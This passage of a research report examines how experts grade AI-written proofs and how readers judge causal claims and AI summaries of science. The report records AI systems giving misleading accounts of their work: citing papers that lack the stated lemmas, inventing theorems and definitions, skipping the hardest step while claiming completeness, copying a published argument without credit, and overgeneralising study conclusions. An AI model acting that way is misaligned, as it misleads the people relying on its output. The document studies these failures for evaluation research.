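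Explanatory value and validity can also coincide. The lowest score went to a computer calculation that finds solutions very close to 1 and 4, which is doubtful as a proof. But the experiment didn't include a well-written proof with a false step, which might well have scored highly.

### Which kind of expertise helps

The comparison between mathematicians and students can't show which part of expertise matters, because mathematicians have more general training and usually more practice in grading. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made a narrower comparison in *When LLMs Help*. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants marked 30 student answers to a five-part proof question from a computer science course. One graduate and one undergraduate assistant marked each answer, using the same written criteria.

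The two assistants gave the same mark for the quality of the solution in 87% of the 150 parts. Of the 20 disagreements, 17 were on the same two parts of the question. The assistants often disagreed because one had missed an error. Mahinpei and colleagues don't report that the undergraduates missed more errors. They also had no independent expert verdict, so the assistants could have agreed on a wrong mark.

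OpenAI's o3-mini marked the same answers and agreed less often with people, matching the graduates 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63% of the time. It often identified real mistakes but deducted more marks for them, and it also deducted marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. Even the undergraduates knew these conventions, but a grader who knew more mathematics and had no experience of the course might not.

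Mahinpei and colleagues also asked 13 other assistants to rank written feedback without knowing its source. In the 81 cases with feedback from the AI, a graduate and an undergraduate, the AI's came first 28 times, the graduate's 25 and the undergraduate's 15. In the rest, the assistants preferred to write their own. The graduates may have been better at explaining errors, but ranking feedback doesn't measure who finds more errors.

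All of these experiments used arguments written by people. Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas (2025), in *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses*, asked 17 students about their use of AI in three online courses, which allowed them to use Microsoft Copilot for homework if they evaluated its answers. One student said that the AI's mistakes were unlike a person's and "very obvious to spot", and compared the work to debugging code. But Klawa and colleagues didn't test how many errors the students found, and students can't report the ones they missed.

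The strongest evidence is for general mathematical training, at least for short, elementary proofs. Inglis and Alcock found that first-year students often accepted a proof that assumed its own conclusion, while no mathematician did. They compared only first-year students and research mathematicians, so it isn't clear how much training a grader needs.

General mathematical training isn't always enough to evaluate harder proofs. All eight of Weber's mathematicians had doctorates and had refereed for journals, but four couldn't decide whether one step in a published number theory proof was justified. They had only 45 minutes for the harder arguments and might have worked it out eventually, but a number theorist would probably have recognised the step sooner. This evidence is indirect, since no specialists took part, but it is a good reason to give AI-written research proofs to evaluators who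 work in the relevant field.

Practice in grading has the least evidence behind it. It probably helps most with deciding what an author may leave out, the question that troubled mathematicians in Argument 3. Only one of Weber's eight mathematicians had taught an introductory proof course. Whoever commissions the grading can supply some of this knowledge by telling graders which theorems the author may use without proof. To notice a false lemma, graders still need to ask why each step follows and know enough mathematics to judge the answer.

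## How experts have graded AI-generated proofs

The mathematicians in those experiments read human-written arguments. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts to grade proofs by AI systems, on problems ranging from school competitions to unpublished research. A grader's verdict depends partly on what they see alongside the proof and which verdicts they can choose from. Because none of these groups planted errors in the proofs, their records show which errors the experts caught but give only indirect evidence about the errors they missed.

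### A yes-or-no verdict on competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level. The 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it.

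A web page showed each judge the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge could comment on individual sentences, then had to label the whole proof correct or incorrect and explain why. Written guidelines limited how many small omissions a correct proof could contain. Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. They could also decline to grade a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. If no other judge graded the convoluted ones, the corpus leaves out some of the proofs that are hardest to check.

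After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible problems, such as logical gaps or missing steps. The model had instructions not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

Such a summary could also bias a judge. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' before and after introducing the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. But a summary could draw a judge's attention to a harmless omission and away from a real gap without changing the overall rate of agreement much. o4-mini had also written 1,615 of the proofs, almost a third of the corpus, and it was worse at judging its own proofs than those of other models. If it missed an error while writing a proof,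 it might well have left the same error out of the summary.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure as the human accuracy on the task, but it measures agreement between two people, because nobody had an independent record of which proofs were correct. To estimate accuracy from it, suppose that each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

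(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. On this estimate, a single judge is right about 95% of the time.

The assumption that the judges err independently is the weak point, because a well-hidden error can fool both, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had missed an error. So the judges probably accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected correct ones, and two judges are likely to share that kind of mistake.

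The same 90.4% was also the benchmark for AI judges. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that AI models judge proofs about as well as people. The comparison is reasonable because both figures measure agreement with human verdicts. Under the same assumptions as before, GPT-5's error rate on a single attempt would be about 6%. But GPT-5 could miss the same hidden errors that people miss, and this would again be counted as a success.

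For one part of the corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with the right final answer and had the judges check whether the reasoning was valid. o3's score fell by almost 30% when solutions needed a valid proof as well as the right answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 contained an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

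### A six-step scale for university proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, gave graders six possible scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Unlike a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", this scale lets graders record that a proof is nearly complete. A proof with a fundamental logical failure earned 0.25, and one with only an oversight in the presentation earned 0.9, the lowest passing score.

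Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The 48 graders had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and each graded problems in a field where they had published. They spent over 1,000 hours grading, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, including second graders' time.

For each proof, a grader gave a score, a written justification and a copy with the errors marked. Gonzalez and colleagues told graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its method differed from the reference solution's. Two experts graded independently whenever possible, and a third settled their disagreements. A model that still returned nothing after three retries scored 0, so a low average can reflect technical failures as well as bad mathematics.

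The graders used criteria that AI models had drafted for each problem and human experts had revised. Seven AI judges applied the same criteria, and several were much more generous than the experts. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Llama's average scores were up to 0.36 higher than the experts', Qwen 2.5 Max's up to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's up to 0.18. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that such judges sometimes reward persuasive language even when the logic is unsound.

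This result may differ from the finding that GPT-5 judges about as well as people because the two projects tested different AI judges on different mathematics, and because putting a proof on a six-step scale is harder than labelling it correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues also found large differences between models. GPT-4.1, for instance, matched their human labels only 61.4% of the time.

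The experts' verdicts varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations but on only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that proofs about differential equations often follow a recipe, whereas combinatorics often requires a new construction. A model's record of sound proofs in one subject is therefore little reason to trust its proofs in another.

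### Early verdicts on research proofs

Research problems are harder to grade because they may have no textbook solution and only a few people may know the field. Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme when they released the first batch of First Proof questions in February 2026. A question could have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert had to assess each answer.

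OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. But mathematicians found potential holes in at least one of those six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The organisers had also tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, on the questions. The models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review.

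An expert's early opinion of a proof can also hold up under closer checking. One of the open problems in *ProofCouncil* came from a member of the team that built the system, so the team gave the AI's solution to three outside experts. They judged the result new and the argument likely correct. The team member and the experts have since verified most of the proof while preparing a paper about it.

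In both cases, "likely correct" was a provisional verdict, pending further reading. The organisers found some first-batch solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, and couldn't always tell how much of the work humans had done. For the second batch, they ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

### Refereeing the second batch

In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues graded AI-written proofs much as a mathematics journal would (*First Proof Second Batch*). They gave four AI systems ten new research problems. Each problem's contributors already had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The systems returned 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault stopped one system from answering one problem.

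Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard to referee the solutions. The editors replaced the names of the AI systems with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. At least two referees read each solution, and the editors added a third for some of them, depending on how intricate the solution looked. The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own judgements. The editorial board then read the reports and chose a single verdict for each solution:

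| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that an author can readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed.

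Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field was going to fix the gap. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in the result not to need to see the correction. This rule addresses how much an author may leave out, which mathematicians in earlier experiments had disagreed about. A proof with a gap could pass if any specialist could fill the gap.

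The editors also said that a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Under this rule, three solutions to a problem about a variant of the paper Möbius band passed although they relied heavily on a published paper by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting it. One of them adapted parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, and the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a person had submitted it.

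*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that "minor revisions" doesn't mean a proof was ready to publish. The survey also cautions that the headline result, at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems, is a total across all four systems. The best single system passed on six.

### Proofs that covered only some cases

One of the problems shows how referees treated incomplete coverage. In it, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability p. For which values of p is the total of the switched-on weights at least p with probability at least p, for every choice of weights?

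When p = 0.4, three weights of 1/3 are a counterexample. One weight gives only 0.333, so at least two have to be on. The probability of this is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4.

Even the problem's contributors don't have a complete answer. They can prove the claim for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspect that it holds up to 1/3. One AI solution proved it for p = 1/n, where n is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/n, where n is any whole number from 6 upwards. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2. The solution left many values of p undecided, but its results were correct and partly new, and all three referees recommended minor revisions.

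Another solution also proved the claim when p is 1 divided by a whole number, but then asserted that no other values except 0 work. This is false, because the successful solution covers p = 2/7. Both referees recommended rejection, both for this error and because the proof repeated a published argument without citing it. Still, the comparison suggests that the referees accepted a partial proof when its author claimed no more than it proved.

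Other solutions left the general case unproved in less obvious ways. On a problem about lattices, one system split the proof into cases, solved an easy one and then used an unjustified claim to declare the whole problem solved. All three referees recommended rejection.

A proof about a random process depended on a property, described in the solution as the "key point", that had to hold everywhere. The proof failed because it cited a result that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as they have probability zero. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but 1/2 is not. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

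An AI-generated proof can also cite sources that do not establish what it claims. In a problem about matroids, structures that generalise independence, one system presented a crucial statement as a known fact and cited two sources. One source proves the statement only in a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

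### False lemmas and invented theorems

Two more solutions to the problem about weights depended on lemmas that their cited sources don't contain. The referees found an explicit counterexample to one lemma, and the other would have implied a form of an unproved conjecture. The rest of the solution that used the second lemma was straightforward and appeared correct, so a grader who trusted the citations would have found nothing wrong.

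In a geometry problem, one system cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it named, an earlier work by the mathematician who had set the problem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove. Another system invented a definition of the central concept in its problem and attributed it to a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality. In these cases the referees needed to know the literature as well as how to check a deduction.

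Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees repeatedly saw AI systems work through the routine parts of a proof in meticulous detail and then pass over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A grader who checks a few lines at random will mostly see correct mathematics, because most of the lines are routine. A grader with limited time would do better to identify the hardest step and read it first.

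Poor writing made some proofs harder to check. One solution to the lattice problem was judged "essentially flawless", but a referee said that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was quite difficult to check line by line. The referee reports record only the errors that referees found, so any error they missed in a proof like this would not appear in the results.

### How often the referees disagreed

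The editors' written summaries show whether the referees gave the same recommendation for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 and differed on two. One referee rated the first of these "essentially flawless" and another gave it "minor revisions". The second was the matroid proof with the unsuitable citations, where the referees debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection. Neither difference affected whether the solution passed. The other 15 summaries don't give each referee's recommendation, so there may have been more disagreements.

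The referees agreed much more closely than the 12 mathematicians in the experiment who split evenly over a short calculus argument. One reason may be that many of the AI solutions were easy to judge. Two tried to prove that a true statement was false, and at least five of the rejected solutions included an admission that the proof was incomplete. The referees also had a rule for the boundary that mattered most, and could discuss the mathematics while they worked. That discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

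### Separate scores in the third batch

In the second batch, referees gave each proof a single verdict, so "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof with bad citations. In the next round, they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five AI systems on ten new problems, and First Proof published the results the following week, on 14 October 2026.

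Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a problem without a submission scored 0. This made a wrong proof worse than no proof, which was meant to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers that referees would have to read. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the threshold for a correct solution as 0.5. The ProofCouncil system reached it on nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven and MerLean on four. Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached it on three but submitted only five solutions. Humanize, which runs on a model that anyone can download, reached it on none.

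A proof with small errors can score 0.5, so these counts may include imperfect proofs. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. ProofCouncil's rise from six passes to nine is therefore only a rough sign of progress.

The separate scores show that a proof's writing is a poor guide to its correctness. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses received a negative average score for exposition. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and only four of GPT-6 Astra's. A grader who treated every hard-to-read proof as unsound would have rejected several correct ones.

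Producing these scores also took much more work than checking an answer against a known result. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes another AI system, whose developers tried it on the same ten problems and had a language model compare the results with the published answers. They state that this compared statements and did not review the proofs.

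### How many accepted proofs are invalid

Someone who relies on an accepted proof needs to know how often accepted proofs are invalid. That depends on the grader and on how many of the graded proofs were valid. Suppose an expert grades 100 AI-written proofs, of which 40 are valid, and accepts 90% of the valid proofs and 20% of the invalid ones. The expert then accepts 36 valid proofs and 12 invalid ones, so a quarter of the accepted proofs are invalid, even though the expert gave the right verdict on 84 of the 100.

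In general, if a share v of the proofs is valid, and the grader accepts a share a of the valid ones and a share b of the invalid ones, then the invalid share of the accepted proofs is

(1 − v)b / (va + (1 − v)b).

The same grader, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, gets very different results from different sets of proofs:

| Valid proofs per 100 | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid share of accepted proofs |
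|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 4 | 5% |
| 40 | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| 27 | about 24 | about 15 | 38% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 67% |

The pass rate in the third row is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's in combinatorics. The acceptance rates are invented, but the table shows why an "accepted" label means less when the problems are hard for the AI system.

As a rough example, judges for the Open Proof Corpus labelled 43% of its proofs correct. If each judge makes the wrong call on 5% of proofs, whether valid or invalid, then about 7% of the proofs labelled correct are invalid. If all the mistakes are false acceptances, the same rate of disagreement between judges would mean that each accepts about 8% of invalid proofs. About 62 of every 100 proofs would be invalid, and a judge would accept five of them, which is 12% of the 43 labelled correct. Both estimates assume that judges make mistakes independently, and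 both are too low if judges tend to miss the same errors.

How much a second grader helps depends on the same assumption. In the example with 40 valid proofs, suppose that a proof now needs approval from two equally good graders. If their mistakes are independent, they accept on average 32.4 valid proofs and 2.4 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls from 25% to about 7%. They also wrongly reject 7.6 valid proofs instead of 4. But if both graders accept the same 12 invalid proofs and make independent mistakes only on the valid ones, the invalid share rises to 27%.

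Agreement between graders can't show which of these situations applies. To find out, researchers would need proofs whose errors they know in advance, such as sound proofs from which they have removed a case or a necessary step. They could then count how many graders notice the gaps and check whether several miss the same ones.

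## Judging causal explanations

A reader can't check a causal explanation from the text alone, as they could a proof, because whether one thing causes another depends on facts outside the text. Suppose an AI system explains that a company's customers pay their bills because they get reminders. A grader who understands every sentence still needs to know how many customers pay without a reminder, and whether those customers resemble the ones who got one.

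### One payment or payments in general

"Ms Novak paid because we reminded her" is a *singular causal claim*, a claim that one particular event caused another. "Reminders make customers pay" is a *general causal claim*, a claim that one kind of event tends to cause another. Either can be true when the other is false. Ms Novak may have forgotten her bill until the reminder came, even if most customers ignore reminders. Or reminders may generally work, but she had already arranged to pay when hers arrived.

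An explanation can shift from one claim to the other, for example by starting with customers who paid after a reminder and ending by recommending reminders at every branch. The author has to infer that the reminders caused those customers to pay, and then that reminders would also work at the other branches. A grader needs to check both inferences, because evidence for one may not support the other.

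### From observed payments to a cause

Suppose a company reminded 100 customers to pay and 80 of them did. An explanation could describe all 80 payments accurately and still give no evidence that reminders work, because 80 of another 100 customers paid without one. Adding more reminded customers wouldn't help, since the explanation would still lack a comparison with customers who weren't reminded.

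Equal rates don't show that reminders are useless, either. The company may have sent them mainly to customers who tend to pay late:

| Customers | Paid with a reminder | Paid without one |
|---|---|---|
| Usually pay on time | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Often pay late | 62 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Among the punctual customers, 90% paid whether or not they got a reminder. Among the late payers, about 78% paid if they got a reminder and 40% if they didn't. The totals match only because the reminded group contained so many late payers. If the company had mainly reminded punctual customers instead, reminders could have looked effective even if they had no effect.

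A randomised trial reduces this problem by letting chance decide who gets a reminder, which tends to spread the late payers evenly between the two groups. Suppose one branch runs such a trial, and 80 of 100 customers who get a reminder pay, compared with 60 of 100 who don't. If reminders had no effect, a gap this large would occur only a few times in a thousand trials. This is good evidence that reminders increased payments at that branch, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 percentage points.

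The trial still doesn't show which customers paid *because* of the reminder. Taking the rates at face value, if reminders never put anyone off paying, then 20 of the 80 reminded payers wouldn't have paid otherwise. If reminders did put some customers off, they must have persuaded more than 20 others to produce the same gap. They can't have persuaded more than 40, because only 40 in 100 customers fail to pay without a reminder. So the reminder caused between a quarter and a half of the 80 payments. Claiming that it caused Ms Novak's payment requires evidence about her.

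### From one branch to every branch

The trial examined only one branch, so it cannot establish that "reminders increase payments at every branch." A trial with 20,000 customers at the same branch would measure the effect there more precisely, but it would not show whether reminders increase payments at a branch with different customers.

Suppose that 40 in 100 customers don't pay without a reminder, 25 because they forget and 15 because they don't have the money. The reminder gets 20 of the forgetful customers to pay. At a second branch, 60 in 100 also pay without a reminder, but only 5 forget and 35 don't have the money. If the reminder works on four out of five forgetful customers there too, it raises payments from 60 to 64. At a branch where nobody forgets, the reminder has no effect, so that branch is a counterexample to the general claim.

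Knowing how a cause works therefore helps a grader decide what to ask about the next branch. But someone has to find out whether forgetting really is the reason, because it is just as easy to write "Reminders work because people forget" about the company where 80% of both groups paid as about the branch with the successful trial.

### Plausible stories as evidence

People often offer a story about how something could happen as evidence that it does. In research published in 1991, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school and how they would prove their answer. A story about how uninterested parents could lead a child to fail counted as "pseudoevidence", while a comparison between children with involved and uninvolved parents counted as genuine evidence. *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) reports that 66% of college-educated participants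 gave genuine evidence on this topic, compared with 29% of the others.

Brem and Rips suspected that some people told stories only because they had no facts available. They asked 20 people, all with at least two years of college, about 16 social issues. Half had to give the evidence they would use to convince someone, while the other half could imagine having any information they wanted. Of the answers classed as genuine evidence or pseudoevidence, 35% were genuine in the first group and 58% in the second. References to authorities, which counted as neither, numbered 6 in the first group and 35 in the second. Many people therefore do know what good evidence looks like. Yet the second group still produced 41 general stories, and rated them about as highly as the first group rated theirs.

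Brem and Rips then tested whether people recognise good evidence when someone else supplies it. In one experiment, 24 undergraduates saw a single piece of evidence for each opinion. In another, 20 undergraduates saw eight kinds of evidence for the same opinion on one page, with encouragement to compare them. These are some of the average ratings, where 7 is the strongest:

| Evidence | Seen alone | Seen beside the alternatives |
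|---|---|---|
| General story of how the cause works | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| The same kind of story about a specific example | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| One comparison with and without the cause | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Several such comparisons | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Field study with random assignment | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Undergraduates who saw one piece of evidence at a time rated a story almost as highly as a randomised study. Those who could see the alternatives rated the study much higher than the story. The two experiments used different people and small samples, and the second also told participants to compare the evidence, so it isn't clear how much seeing the alternatives helped by itself. Still, someone who reads a single AI-written explanation is in much the same position as the first group.

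In the same ratings, anecdotes scored only 0.1 points below a field study when readers saw them alone. In one anecdote, a person's mother quit teaching because she worked around the clock for students who didn't care. But Brem and Rips never paired an anecdote with statistics that contradicted it, so the ratings can't show which one readers would believe.

More recent work suggests that the habit of using explanations in place of evidence is widespread. Kuhn and Modrek found it to be common among young adolescents, community college students and a cross-section of adults, and saw little improvement with age.

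Brem and Rips don't think that relying on a plausible story is always irrational. People often have to act before anyone has collected good evidence, and plausibility can narrow the options. The danger is forgetting which parts of the story are assumptions. This argument is a reasonable defence of someone deciding what to investigate next, but it doesn't apply to a grader who has to judge whether an explanation establishes its claim.

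### Correlations read as causes

People often draw the wrong conclusion even when they can compare outcomes with and without a supposed cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) describes a common laboratory task in which participants see the records of 20 to 100 patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a pill and whether they recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without the pill, for example 40%. Participants then rate the pill's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and psychologists treat any rating above 0 as a sign of an "illusion of causality". This standard is strict because a careful person who has seen only 20 patients can't rule out a small effect.

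Readers of research reports have to notice how the researchers made their comparison. In *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015) ran three experiments in which people read a short description of a study and selected the conclusions they thought followed from it. Some descriptions said that researchers had assigned people to groups at random, and others described a survey. Readers drew causal conclusions equally often from both. Across the three scenarios, 63% of readers did so for the surveys.

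Readers were also more likely to choose the causal direction that matched common sense. A survey might find that boys who play more video games are more aggressive in the playground. This finding fits equally well with games causing aggression and with aggressive boys choosing to play more games.

Quillette's *The Other Crisis in Psychology* (2019) describes an experiment of this kind about self-esteem and academic performance. Here too, readers of the survey version were as likely as readers of the experimental version to conclude that self-esteem leads to success, and their education made little difference. Both versions ended by reporting a positive correlation, so a reader who skimmed the method would have had no reason to treat them differently.

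If readers accept surveys and experiments equally, they may trust surveys too much or give experiments too little credit. In a University of Pittsburgh doctoral dissertation, Willett points out that researchers have concentrated on mistakes about observational studies and rarely asked whether people understand why experiments better justify causal claims.

Adding an explanation to observational data can make people more likely to interpret the data as causal. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports a randomised experiment on an online education platform, where explanatory language strongly affected whether students saw an observational study as causal. The experiment used only one example, and it was a special case because smoking does cause cancer, so students could have been right about smoking but still misjudged what the study had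 shown.

### What scientific training changes

Teaching people specifically about correlation seems to help more than education in general. Mueller and Coon found that students' error rate fell from 28% to 7% over the term in an introductory psychology course that emphasised how to interpret correlations.

More advanced students can still struggle to judge causal claims. At a large university in the American Midwest, 97 third- and fourth-year psychology students read news stories that drew causal conclusions from correlations. Before their research methods course covered the subject, 48% gave ratings above the midpoint for how well the study supported its claim. These ratings may exaggerate the problem. One student gave a study the highest mark for quality but objected in writing that it made causal claims. Students may also have taken "support" to mean that the evidence was consistent with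 the claim, which it was. Asking people what else could explain the result shows more clearly whether they have noticed the gap between the correlation and the causal claim.

Training can also produce the opposite mistake. In *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025) gave 124 students an exam question about a survey that found a correlation between mood and social media use. Most students (63%) correctly answered that either could be causing the other. Only 6% concluded that one caused the other, but 31% said that neither could be causing the other.

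Stevens and colleagues suspect that the slogan "correlation does not equal causation" and absurd examples, such as the correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks, are partly to blame. They asked one question at one college, so the 31% may not hold elsewhere. The mistake resembles that of a student who learns that examples don't prove anything and then rejects every argument by cases. Correlation alone doesn't show whether a causal claim is true or false, so a grader who calls the claim false has also made an unsupported judgement.

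Scientists often make causal claims that their evidence doesn't support. Gunseor and Bleske-Rechek (2018), in *Does the Language Fit the Evidence?*, examined the titles and abstracts of 660 conference posters and 651 articles from 11 psychology journals. Over half used clear causal language, and fewer than half of those described a design or findings that clearly justified it. AI systems therefore learn from and summarise texts that already contain unsupported causal claims.

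### When AI summaries claim too much

Carro and colleagues asked AI models to write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. Taking the role of a journalist, GPT-4o mini wrote a headline with a causal claim for 35.4% of the abstracts, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17.5%. These figures include hedged claims, such as one that being called Niko "might" affect Mastercard's share price. An earlier study found exaggerated causal claims in 22% of human-written press releases. The comparison is rough, because some of the models' headlines read like jokes and the models were writing catchy headlines about ridiculous pairs of variables.

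A summary can also name the right cause but misstate how widely it applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a result for certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It might also put a past result into the present tense or turn a finding into a recommendation.

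In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies worsened the results for every model in this table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they didn't test that explanation.

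They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

Some changes matter more than others. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the dose, duration and comparison. In another case, an abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. Both count as overgeneralisations, but only the first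 is likely to mislead a doctor much.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to the originals, and deliberately did not assess whether the broader claims were true. A present-tense conclusion may be well supported by other research. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still overstate a finding if the source overstates it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an AI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. This evidence is only suggestive because a model did the rating, but a grader who checks a summary against the abstract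 alone could miss limits stated later in the paper.

### How readers understand an unqualified sentence

The harm done by dropping a qualification depends on how readers interpret the remaining sentence. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a *generic*, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic because it doesn't say how many statins or patients it covers.

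Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all groups, including two AI models, the past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30. For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher.

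Peters and colleagues found that changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings more than laypeople's, although they had expected scientists to be less sensitive to wording. An AI summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" may therefore mislead trained readers too, because it removes a cue they use.

These results show how people interpret a sentence, but not how accurately they judge it. Participants saw no data, and nobody had established how widely each conclusion applied, so the scientists' lower ratings could be more accurate or too cautious. Some participants may also have rated how much the sentence claimed rather than how much they believed. Peters and colleagues think this can't fully explain the results, because wording affected credibility differently, with past-tense claims scoring slightly higher on credibility than generics. But they agree that their questions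 didn't fully separate the two.

Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred a generic statement with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often citing its clarity and confidence. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants.

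Whether readers notice when an AI summary claims more than the research supports is a separate question. *LLM or Human? (2026)* compares how people perceive abstracts written by people, written by AI and edited by AI, but it focuses on trust and the quality of information. A fluent summary could do well on both and still overstate the findings.

### Diagnoses of system failures

Some of the most direct evidence on how people grade AI-written causal explanations comes from cloud computing. When an online service fails, engineers look for the *root cause*, such as a faulty update or a wrong setting, so that they can fix it. This is a singular causal claim about one failure, and engineers can often test it, for example by undoing the change and seeing whether the service recovers. (A model's account of why it gave a certain answer is also a singular causal claim, but a harder one to check.)

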